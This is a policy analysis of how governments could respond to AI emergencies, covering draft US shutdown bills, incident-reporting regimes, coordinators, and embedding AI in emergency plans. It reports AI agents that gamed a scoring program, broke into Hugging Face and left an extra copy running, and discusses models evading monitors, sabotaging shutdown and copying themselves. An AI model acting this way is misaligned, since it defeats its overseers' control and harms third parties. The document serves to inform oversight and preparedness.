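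The two full federal bills differ most in when they let the government act. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security must determine that an incident "has occurred" before it can issue an order. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Testers' discovery that a released model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not alone allow an order, and neither would the theft of a model's files by people. Fable's jailbreak would not have met the test either, so the department could not have used this act to do what Commerce did in June.

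Other parts of the same definition are very broad. A covered incident can also be a model hiding an action from a monitor, interfering with an instruction to shut down, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if this causes no harm. Coding agents that cheat on their tasks arguably pursue unintended goals already, so on a literal reading the department might have grounds to issue an order on almost any day. The act does require the response to be proportionate. CISA could update by rule which companies and systems the act covers, but the act does not direct it to refine the definition of an incident.

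The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce act before any harm occurs, but only against a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. Its thresholds for catastrophe are much higher than 10 deaths or $100 million. An order can restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. By default, it also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by making a slightly different copy.

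### Linking reports to action

An official cannot issue an emergency order without knowing that something is wrong. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a system in which reports from companies lead directly to government action. It borrows from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, and has three phases.

In the first phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. It might claim that the model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. Any later event that weakens one of the case's claims counts as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. Ortega prefers this to asking staff whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, because the developer has already done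 much of the thinking.

The second phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours, perhaps through an emergency phone line, and the agency coordinates containment where necessary. In Ortega's hypothetical example, someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid company. The developer calls after six hours, and the agency warns the company and passes the attacker's details to the police.

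In the third phase, the agency investigates, with legal access to the developer's records and the model. It can then order every relevant developer to fix the weakness it finds. In the example, the agency discovers a new jailbreak and requires companies to test their models against it before release.

Ortega leaves open which agency would do all this, so an existing department could take it on. The historical examples fit that position fairly well. By Ortega's account, the Federal Aviation Administration shut American airspace on 11 September 2001 within about an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. It already had the authority and knew whom to call. But it was also a specialist aviation regulator, so the example supports giving clear powers to experts more than giving them to just any existing department.

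The scheme also gives developers a reason to make fewer claims in their national security cases, because fewer claims produce fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the government could review each case before release to make sure it includes the important claims. This review would need technical staff, and the paper sets aside whether an agency would have them.

Reporting deadlines would have largely determined whether such powers could help in July. If the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline had run from 5 July, when OpenAI found its package server compromised, it would have expired on 20 July, the day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack. The seven-day deadline in Moran's separate reporting bill, described in *AI models are escaping their cages*, would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. Ortega's 24-hour deadline would have required a report before OpenAI resumed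 the tests on 7 July, but that scheme covers only publicly released models, and the prototype was internal. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but officials would have had to conclude that the compromised server pointed to a possible catastrophe. Under the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI could have argued that the whole incident was part of structured testing, which the act excludes. Homeland Security could have answered that a test is no longer structured once the agents are breaking into another company, but by then the escape had happened. By 20 July OpenAI was stopping the tests itself, so an order would mainly have required it to preserve its records and let officials verify the shutdown, which might have revealed the extra copy before OpenAI found it on 29 July.

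### Judging an imminent danger

An official has to know what a model can do, who has access to it and how well its safeguards work to decide that a catastrophe is impending. Commerce has some of that knowledge in CAISI. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis before the June order, he replied that CAISI handled assessments. Homeland Security has no equivalent. CISA's staff can judge an attack's effect on a network, but they would need help to judge the model behind it.

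It is hard to tell from the events of June whether Commerce judges risks well. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and found that it exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Kessler maintained that the government had made its own assessment of the risks. But officials gave Anthropic their evidence only verbally, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that the public accounts conflict, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department misread a small problem or knew of a larger one.

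In both bills, consultation is meant to supply the missing expertise. Homeland Security would have to consult Commerce and the intelligence chief, which could bring in CAISI's test results and secret information about foreign attackers. The department would not need their agreement, so a consultation could be as quick as a phone call. The Kill Switch Act also makes the judgement easier, since officials can establish that a model has sabotaged a shutdown more confidently than they can predict a disaster, but they have to wait for the sabotage to happen.

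At Commerce, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, a subordinate whom the Secretary appoints and can overrule. The FRONTIER Act also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who never published any could skip the assessment. The private assessors that the largest developers would have to hire are a better check. They would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Supporters of emergency powers can fairly say that a department does not need to employ every expert itself, but it needs someone who can tell it when an assessor or a company is wrong.

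### A department with other aims

Commerce promotes American business, and Homeland Security runs immigration enforcement. Either might hesitate to shut down a valuable American product, or might use a safety power to get something else. Kessler's testimony is an early sign of the second danger. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next AI company join its voluntary scheme for reviewing models, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not join. The Center for American Progress describes the result as licensing in practice, without explicit authority from Congress.

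Companies might also try to use such a power against each other. Kessler would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the June letter. He insisted that the decision was based on the department's evaluation, not a phone call. War on the Rocks argues that without a structured institution, companies' unverified claims can determine what the government does.

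A separate agency would have fewer competing aims, but its head would still face pressure from the president and the industry. Whichever body holds the power, much of the protection against abuse has to come from the limits Congress sets on it.

The FRONTIER Act limits the Secretary's orders mainly by how long they can last. A provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgement, expires after 45 days at most. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. A company has ten days after receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and a decision is due within 30 days of the request. But apart from constitutional claims, no court can review the order until it becomes final. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so an identical one under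 this act could begin and end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it.

The Kill Switch Act does the opposite, allowing early court review but setting no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the appeals court without waiting for a final order. But if it lost there, it would depend on the department to end the order. Congress could combine the better part of each bill by letting judges review an order early and making it lapse unless the department renews it. Anthropic's draft goes further by requiring the government to go to court first. That offers the most protection against a politically motivated shutdown, but the government would have to assemble a case when it knew least, perhaps with only hours to act.

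The FRONTIER Act would also bar every federal official, including the president, from getting around its limits by using any other power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of what happened in June, because Commerce could say that it was protecting sensitive technology from foreigners rather than averting a catastrophe. The bar could also block use of the Kill Switch Act, because it applies unless another law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the right to issue it.

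## The case for an AI coordinator or specialist team inside the present system

A government can prepare for an AI emergency without giving anyone a new power to shut models down. The FBI would keep its investigations, CISA its work with victims and Commerce its export controls. The government would decide in advance who calls these bodies together when an AI system causes serious harm, and who supplies the experts to explain the system to them. Supporters like this approach mainly because it is quick. A president or prime minister can name a coordinator in a day and replace the arrangement if it fails, while a new department or emergency power usually takes a law to create and another to undo.

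Supporters can also point out that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials in July without needing a new law, once they had a reason to talk to each other.

### Convening, advising and leading

People use "coordinator" for several different jobs. In the strict sense, a coordinator has authority to convene agencies. This official could get the FBI, CISA and Commerce onto a call at midnight, press them to share what they know and take their disagreements to the president, but could not order the FBI to seize a server or a company to shut down a model.

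The engineers on a rapid response team would read the agents' records, work out whether any copies were still running, and advise whoever was in charge. They would not need authority over other agencies, but without a legal right to enter a developer's systems, they would have to wait for the developer's permission.

A lead agency, unlike a coordinator, has operational powers. A government can choose one in advance for each type of crisis, perhaps its health department for an AI-designed pathogen and its cyber agency for an attack on the power grid. But the type of crisis may not be obvious at first. An official would reasonably have sent Hugging Face's report to the cyber agencies before anyone knew that the cause was a test at an AI laboratory. A coordinator could convene every agency that might be needed and hand the lead to one of them once the cause was clearer.

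A coordinator and a team of engineers work better together. Without the engineers, the coordinator has to rely on the company's account of its own model. The engineers may not know which agency needs their findings unless the coordinator tells them.

### The response team proposed in 2023

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the president, proposed a response team three years before the Hugging Face incident. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) describes an AI Lead Rapid Response Team that would catalogue incidents, record weaknesses in AI systems, test models and coordinate responses to threats. The Commerce Department would lead a group of sponsors that might include the Defense and Energy departments. With shared sponsorship, one team could serve private companies, civilian agencies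 and the armed forces, and do both classified and unclassified work.

The committee's model was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, founded in the 1980s to deal with attacks on the early internet. DARPA put CERT inside an existing research centre, the Software Engineering Institute, and by NAIAC's account CERT had basic capabilities within several months. The committee wanted to put the AI team in a research centre that the government funds but an outside organisation runs. It expected companies to share confidential information more readily there, which matters because the team would have no power to demand it.

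The proposal is less convincing as a plan for emergencies. Only the first of the team's six core activities is mainly about detecting and responding to events, and even that covers everything from deepfake videos to the stability of financial markets. The others include helping companies test their systems, spreading good practice, training federal employees and guiding research. The team was also supposed to handle only risks unique to AI, leaving existing cyber risks to others. July's break-in was both a conventional intrusion and a failure of AI containment, so the team and the cyber agencies would have had to decide during the incident who was responsible for it. The proposal also doesn't explain which sponsor would come first if several needed the engineers at once.

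The federal government does not appear to have created the team. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced a testing institute at NIST, which later became CAISI. That month the Software Engineering Institute, where CERT was based, set up its own AI security incident response team to study flaws in AI systems and attacks on them. This team took up some of the technical work, but without the group of sponsoring departments or the national role that the committee had in mind.

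### Britain's plans for incidents involving AI agents

The British government has committed money to a specialist response capability but has not announced who would lead it. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) committed £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say how much each would receive.

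A second statement followed on 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was taking "the first steps" and developing its plans with three bodies:

- the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on cyber defence
- the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport
- AISI, with its 100 or more technical specialists

The capability is meant to establish quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. The statement does not name a lead, describe any powers over AI companies or set a date for finishing the plans. It promises only more work "in the weeks and months ahead". It also leaves unclear whether the capability will be a standing team with engineers on call or a set of procedures for existing staff.

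Ministers have given reasons that support different approaches. In September, Narayan argued that the NCSC's existing advice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself, which seems to support leaving the matter with the cyber agencies. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the ones governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise. The two claims are compatible, because ordinary security measures can prevent incidents that ordinary responders would struggle to contain, but they would lead a government to different spending priorities.

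The prime minister's AI Taskforce looks at first like the natural coordinator. Andy Burnham launched it on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that a senior official, Ollie Ilott, would lead it. In the same week that it broke up its technology department, the government moved AISI into the office that houses the Taskforce, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, would also be the Taskforce's security adviser, according to Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

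But the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives the Taskforce the job of directing AI strategy, spreading AI through public services and encouraging growth. It cites Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce as a model and includes no emergency role. In October Narayan said the Taskforce was leading the government's wider AI work, but did not list it among the bodies helping to plan for agent incidents. The Taskforce has the access to the prime minister that a coordinator would want, and the technical experts are close by. But it also has a growth agenda to deliver, so emergencies could easily come second unless someone on its staff has them as a main duty.

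The rules for reporting incidents are also unsettled. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like July's and whether they were adequate. Narayan said in his October statement that the government was considering how companies might identify and report near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before the House of Lords. Without such reports, a British coordinator would often learn of an incident from the victim or the news.

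On 30 November, Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It could settle which department leads, since the ministers involved would attend. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also describes the government's response to a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled. He ordered an urgent investigation, asked the department to arrange an expert review and had the Cabinet Secretary commission a check of every department's cyber defences. The announcement mentions neither the Taskforce nor the planned response capability. That may be reasonable for an attack by people using AI, which existing cyber teams can treat much like any other, but the new arrangements remain untested. A National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December, would be an obvious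 place to name a lead.

### The White House task force

The American counterpart, President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", also deals mainly with policy. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says its mandate includes reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The force had formally adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

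The Trump AI task force's most concrete work so far concerns a voluntary accord with AI companies. On 3 December, its leaders and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which cites Semafor. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies at the meeting.

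These measures are preventive, and none makes the task force responsible for responding to an incident, though they could help in one. Officials who have spent months negotiating with six companies will know whom to call, and an outside auditor might notice a problem that a company's own staff had dismissed. The choice of leaders is less helpful. The director of national intelligence already has a part in major cyber incidents, but the other leader Ruberry named, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, runs an agency that polices competition and consumer protection. An emergency coordinator would need the FBI and CISA from the first hour. If the president wants the task force to do that job, he could assign it in a short order and have the task force rehearse with both agencies.

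### Coordination across many possible emergencies

Much of the argument for coordination is that it should help in almost any emergency, including ones that nobody has predicted. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to test something close to this in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They start with what a government would need to be able to do across a wide range of crises. They object to the usual method of ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for the ones at the top. Pandemic influenza led Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting preparations did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

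The 28 scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Scenarios within each class vary by three features with two values each, and the aim was to find scenarios for all eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether a few actors or many have the dangerous capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. This method helps keep planners from filling the list with whatever worries them at the time. In an older set of 15 US national planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism, and the list of capabilities that planners drew from the set was also weighted towards terrorism.

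Next they listed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing could take its place?

They also scored each capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. A government can then apply whatever rule suits its priorities. The "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability is needed and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects.

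The method also identifies a "binding set" for each scenario, meaning the capabilities that are at least partly effective and have no substitute. Each set applies to one scenario and is not the cheapest collection that would cover them all. Some loss-of-control scenarios had 12 of the 13 capabilities rated so far in their binding sets, while one scenario about a race to build human-level AI had none. Coordination appeared repeatedly, even in the smallest sets.

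Two forms of coordination, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was when Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Institutional mobilisation then qualified in about one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing a deployed model qualified in about nine (32%). Coordination was therefore useful nearly everywhere but rarely decisive, and a government that built only coordination would still lack the capability most likely to stop the crisis.

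The result is provisional, as the authors admit. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, and gave each at most two ratings. Their method probably also favours coordination, because they assumed that whatever a capability hands off to was already in place but that whatever it depends on was missing. A coordinator therefore gets credit for calling in a containment team that may not exist, while the containment team is rated as if it had no coordinator. A larger panel could check how much this matters by rating the same cases under the opposite assumption.

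Their practical advice takes few enough resources to be worth following on weak evidence. They want governments to name a lead institution for each class of crisis, down to the responsible office where possible, and to check their working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite Chatham House research on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid, which found that officials built such networks during the crises. Loss of control appears to need the most advance work. In the pilot, the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could already do more.

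### Whether agencies listen to a coordinator

The main objection to a coordinator is that busy agencies ignore one who cannot cut their budgets or give them orders. The United States has tried a similar role in cybersecurity. In September 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found it unclear which White House official was responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director the following January.

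The National Cyber Director, whom the Senate must confirm, is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and leads coordination of the federal response to major cyberattacks. But the law does not change any agency head's operational authority or let the director run criminal investigations, intelligence work or military operations. Supporters of an AI coordinator describe a very similar job.

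The director's budget power is advisory. The office reviews agencies' cybersecurity spending proposals and tells agency heads whether they fit the national strategy, but it cannot move money. It gains some influence by working with the White House budget office, and the two began issuing joint spending priorities to agencies in 2022. The first director, Chris Inglis, took up the post in July 2021, but Congress did not provide $21 million to build the office until November.

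The office did get other agencies to accept work. Its 2023 plan for carrying out the national strategy gave each of more than 65 initiatives a responsible agency and a deadline. GAO reviewed the strategy and plan in February 2024 and approved of much in them, but found two important gaps. The office had not set measures of whether the initiatives were improving security, and it had not estimated what they would cost. Those gaps make it harder for a coordinator to show that an agency is falling short, or to argue that the agency needs more money.

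In 2026 the White House still considered the national cyber director's office useful enough to have it help set up the group that shares information on AI and software flaws. But after five years with a national cyber director, neither the office nor any other part of government was an obvious partner for OpenAI when it first responded to the July break-in.

The objection is partly right, although agencies did not simply ignore the director. A coordinator's weakness probably matters most before an emergency, when an agency can send a junior official to an exercise and put off fixing the problems it reveals. Once the president is paying attention, agencies have a strong reason to turn up. A government could address much of the weakness before an emergency by giving an AI coordinator a small budget for exercises, the right to require senior officials to attend, and a direct route to the president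 or prime minister when an agency fails to fix a known problem. If a company refused to cooperate, the coordinator would still need another department's legal powers.

A coordinator and a small technical team in place in July 2026 would probably not have prevented the break-in. If the FBI had passed on Hugging Face's report at once, the coordinator could have asked developers to search their logs, as the FRONTIER Act's office might have done, but at far lower cost. OpenAI might then have found the stolen credentials on 17 July, and could have stopped the tests before its agents attacked its own research computers on 19 July. The better opportunity came on 5 July, when an OpenAI engineer who knew the government's technical team from past exercises might have asked it for a second opinion on the compromised package server. But OpenAI would have been free to ignore the advice and restart the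 tests.

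## The case for adding AI to existing emergency, cyber and security plans

A coordinator has to win the attention of agencies with other work to do. Supporters of embedding would make AI part of that work by adding it to the plans, powers and duties of the bodies that already handle disasters, cyberattacks and threats to national security.

Supporters of this approach argue that most people in an AI emergency would see the effects of a misbehaving model rather than the model itself. These might be a power cut, a bank outage, a collapse in share prices within minutes, or hospitals filling with patients who have the same unfamiliar illness. Grid operators, cyber agencies, financial regulators and health departments already deal with such events, whatever the cause. They have staff on call at night, legal powers and practised routines. If a terrorist designed a pathogen with a model's help,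 a health department would still trace contacts and distribute medicines much as it would in any other outbreak.

Supporters also think that a plan in regular use works better than one reserved for a rare event. Emergency staff use their general plans for floods, power cuts and ransomware, and learn which phone numbers are wrong and which officials need a meeting before they can make a decision. A plan reserved for AI emergencies might go unread for years, and the people who wrote it would probably have changed jobs by the time anyone needed it. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, similarly advises companies to update their existing cyber response plans for AI. He writes that many companies have tested these plans in exercises and real attacks, but few have updated them for AI.

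This argument is stronger for the effects of an AI emergency than for its source. A health department can treat the victims of an engineered pathogen. But it has no routine for finding out which model helped design the pathogen, or for stopping others from asking that model the same questions, so someone has to add those tasks to the plan.

### How to add AI to an emergency plan

A government can embed AI in six steps, mostly by amending documents it already has:

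1. **List AI as a hazard.** Officials add AI incidents to the register or framework that determines what the government prepares for. Until they do, nobody has a clear duty to carry out the other steps.
2. **Name a lead.** One department answers for the response. The entry also says when that department should hand over, for example if the emergency turns out to be mainly an outbreak.
3. **Write an annex.** This covers only what is special to AI, such as how to reach a developer or cloud company at night, how to restrict a model or return to an earlier version, who may authorise each measure, and which services would stop working as a result.
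4. **Set severity levels.** Fixed criteria tell a duty officer when to handle an incident alone and when to wake a minister.
5. **Add AI experts to the call-out list.** Testers from a body such as CAISI or AISI need security clearances and a standing agreement before the emergency, so that they can start work within the hour.
6. **Rehearse.** Officials put an AI scenario into the exercises they already run, then correct the plan.

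An AI annex needs to rank the severity of an incident by how the AI system behaves as well as by the damage done. The behaviour criteria should cover whether the operator can stop the system, whether copies are running elsewhere, and how fast it is spreading. The theft of four code repositories from Hugging Face was fairly minor by damage alone, but it was serious because AI agents carried it out on their own while the company running them did not know.

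Professional incident responders differ on how much of the annex has to be new. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme for a workshop the standards institute held in May 2026, summarises two talks on this. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, described AI incident response as "not a new discipline". His responders would follow the usual phases of preparation, detection, containment and recovery. But containment might mean choosing between stopping an agent halfway through its work, restoring an older version of a model, and isolating a store of data that other systems depend on. Engineers with no experience of incident response would have to help make that choice.

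Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an AI security company, also wanted to keep the usual phases, but argued that AI agents break current plans at one point in each:

- Warning signs may appear in the model's reasoning, where ordinary monitoring does not look.
- Responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it has permission to do, because isolating part of a network may not be enough.
- Recovery has to produce evidence for whoever oversees the system, as well as a repaired system.
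- Investigators cannot reconstruct events unless someone captured the information needed to reproduce them before the incident.

Both companies sell services in this field, so neither man is neutral. July's events support Lambros on the first and last points, since outside investigators could explain the agents' motives only because OpenAI had kept records of their reasoning. Lambros rejected a wholly new model of incident response, so even the more demanding of the two talks is an argument for an annex rather than a separate system.

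### What the United States has delivered

The Trump administration adopted this approach in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine" in government and the private sector (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). The plan assigned NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry to include AI in incident response teams' standards, procedures and technical capabilities, such as "fly-away kits", the equipment that responders take to a site.

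Federal agencies had some guidance to build on. CISA (2025) had published a playbook that January for voluntarily sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents and weaknesses. The playbook explained what CISA would do with the information, and CISA urged its partners to build it into their own response procedures. In April, NIST (2025) finished revising SP 800-61, its general guidance on responding to cyber incidents.

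NIST's next visible step was a workshop on 14 May 2026 to present a roadmap, find the gaps in current guidance and hear how companies already handled AI incidents. Raunak and Cihon opened the day by proposing two categories: attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data, and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. NIST planned to update its cyber guidance for the first and write new recommendations for the second, concentrating on national security and public safety.

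This division of work is sensible because existing cyber plans already cover much of what happens when someone attacks a computer system. The second category needs more new planning. The slides' examples of malfunction include reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. Less than two months later, agents trying to fool a scoring program broke into Hugging Face.

Since then, agencies have mostly published guidance and reports. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices in October for handling incidents involving rogue AI agents. On 2 November NIST released its report on the workshop, which more than 400 people had attended. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), lists the update of SP 800-61 as future work, along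 with better sharing of incident information and clearer responsibilities for the companies that develop and use models. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Fifteen months after the Action Plan, the government had given companies advice but was still working out who should do what. Supporters of embedding are right that an annex is quick to write, but this timetable suggests that a government can put off writing it for a long time when no single official has to deliver it.

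The Action Plan also called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to create an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Companies in many industries use such centres to exchange warnings about cyber threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first for a technology rather than an industry, and it would probably brief the government on what AI companies were finding. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that he had no completion date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted him describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". The White House announced its separate group on AI and software flaws in July, but the AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened.

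Even a working centre would not have closed the reporting gap. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry-backed safety group, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments so that all can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a particular event has happened. An AI-ISAC would mainly share information, so OpenAI could have been an active member and still not told anyone about its compromised package server.

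Embedding also depends on the staffing and influence of the agencies that take on the work. CISA is the obvious agency to handle much of an American AI annex. In July it set up a new system of councils to share information across critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). A report in August urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. This would give the industry access to a range of federal services and tools, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. But CISA has lost many of its staff, and in November Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, found that it was absent from public discussion of the president's new task force. Experts told Geller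 that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with the operators of essential services. If the White House bypasses CISA in ordinary times, it may well do so in an emergency, even if the annex assigns CISA the work.

### Plans in China and reports in California

China has explicitly added AI to its national emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Officials have used these phases for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how the authorities extended them to AI. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security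 as matters that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should establish early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

The detail comes from a guide for providers of generative AI services, which TC260, a national standards committee, drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. It uses the same four phases, sorts incidents into ten categories from an existing national standard, and sets four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Providers should prepare, automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly to incidents, and review their own performance afterwards. Officials who have worked on floods or epidemics would recognise this sequence, and supporters of embedding want AI plans to be familiar in this way.

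Zhang and colleagues are more critical of China's preparations for a catastrophe. They find that its current rules mainly address harmful content and security failures, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk while companies are still developing models remain underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities and to make developers commit in advance to safeguards that apply once a model crosses a set threshold. They compare their emphasis on prevention to caring more about fire-resistant buildings than fire escapes. Their proposal would strengthen the first two phases but add little to the third, when officials have to deal with a model that is already causing harm.

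California has given an existing agency one AI emergency task, receiving warnings. Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Zhang and colleagues note that the deadline is 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office already works with police forces, hospitals and utilities, which gives it an advantage over a new AI office that would need years to build the same contacts. It is less clear what the emergency office's duty officer should do with a short summary of a model's strange behaviour, particularly as the state has only recommended a power to shut models down and has not said which office would hold it.

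### Lessons from earlier crises

Supporters of embedding can cite historical evidence from the policy institute Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (March 2026) studied three crises through published material and interviews. They concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it draws on existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring.

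In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries lent money to failing markets, guaranteed banks and paid for bailouts. They could act quickly because they had emergency powers and understood how one bank's failure spreads to others. The longer-term reforms also built largely on existing institutions. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and the new Financial Stability Board succeeded an older forum.

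WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It encrypted files at over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Private companies and the National Cyber Security Centre led the first response, often through informal contacts. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice did not reach them in time. Afterwards, the British government centralised its response to cyber crises and added cyber risks to its central emergency arrangements.

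Covid was the failure. The World Health Organization was already weak and had no means of enforcing its advice, so most governments improvised separately.

These cases give embedding less support than the headline conclusion implies. Wilkinson and colleagues mainly studied which crises produce lasting international rules, and a body that is good at negotiating reforms after a crisis may not be the right one to run the emergency response. Britain's cyber centre was also new when WannaCry struck, and they attribute its authority to its technical credibility. Supporters of embedding can answer that the centre was not entirely new, because it belonged to GCHQ, the much older signals intelligence agency. But the example fits a specialist team inside the present system at least as well. So do the paper's own recommendations, which include funded, formal crisis roles for AI safety institutes, and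 national crisis response units.

Covid also complicates the argument. Most rich countries had health ministries and pandemic plans in 2020, but many still responded slowly. An existing institution helps only if its plan fits the actual emergency.

### Emergencies that fit no plan, or several

A government may have nobody in charge of responding to an AI failure that matches nothing on its list of hazards. Australia faces this problem now. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within the existing crisis management framework, which gives each listed hazard a leader, a coordinating department and a national plan. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, accepts the framework but argues that AI must be a named category with its own plan.

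The closest hazard on the Australian list is a cyber incident, for which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. The framework defines it as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. Grundy and Sadler point out that nobody has stolen, altered or blocked any data when a model coaches someone through making a biological weapon. Nobody has broken into a model that copies itself and evades its operator, either. Without a better category, officials would probably still treat both as cyber incidents, and so call the wrong people to the meeting and follow the wrong instructions.

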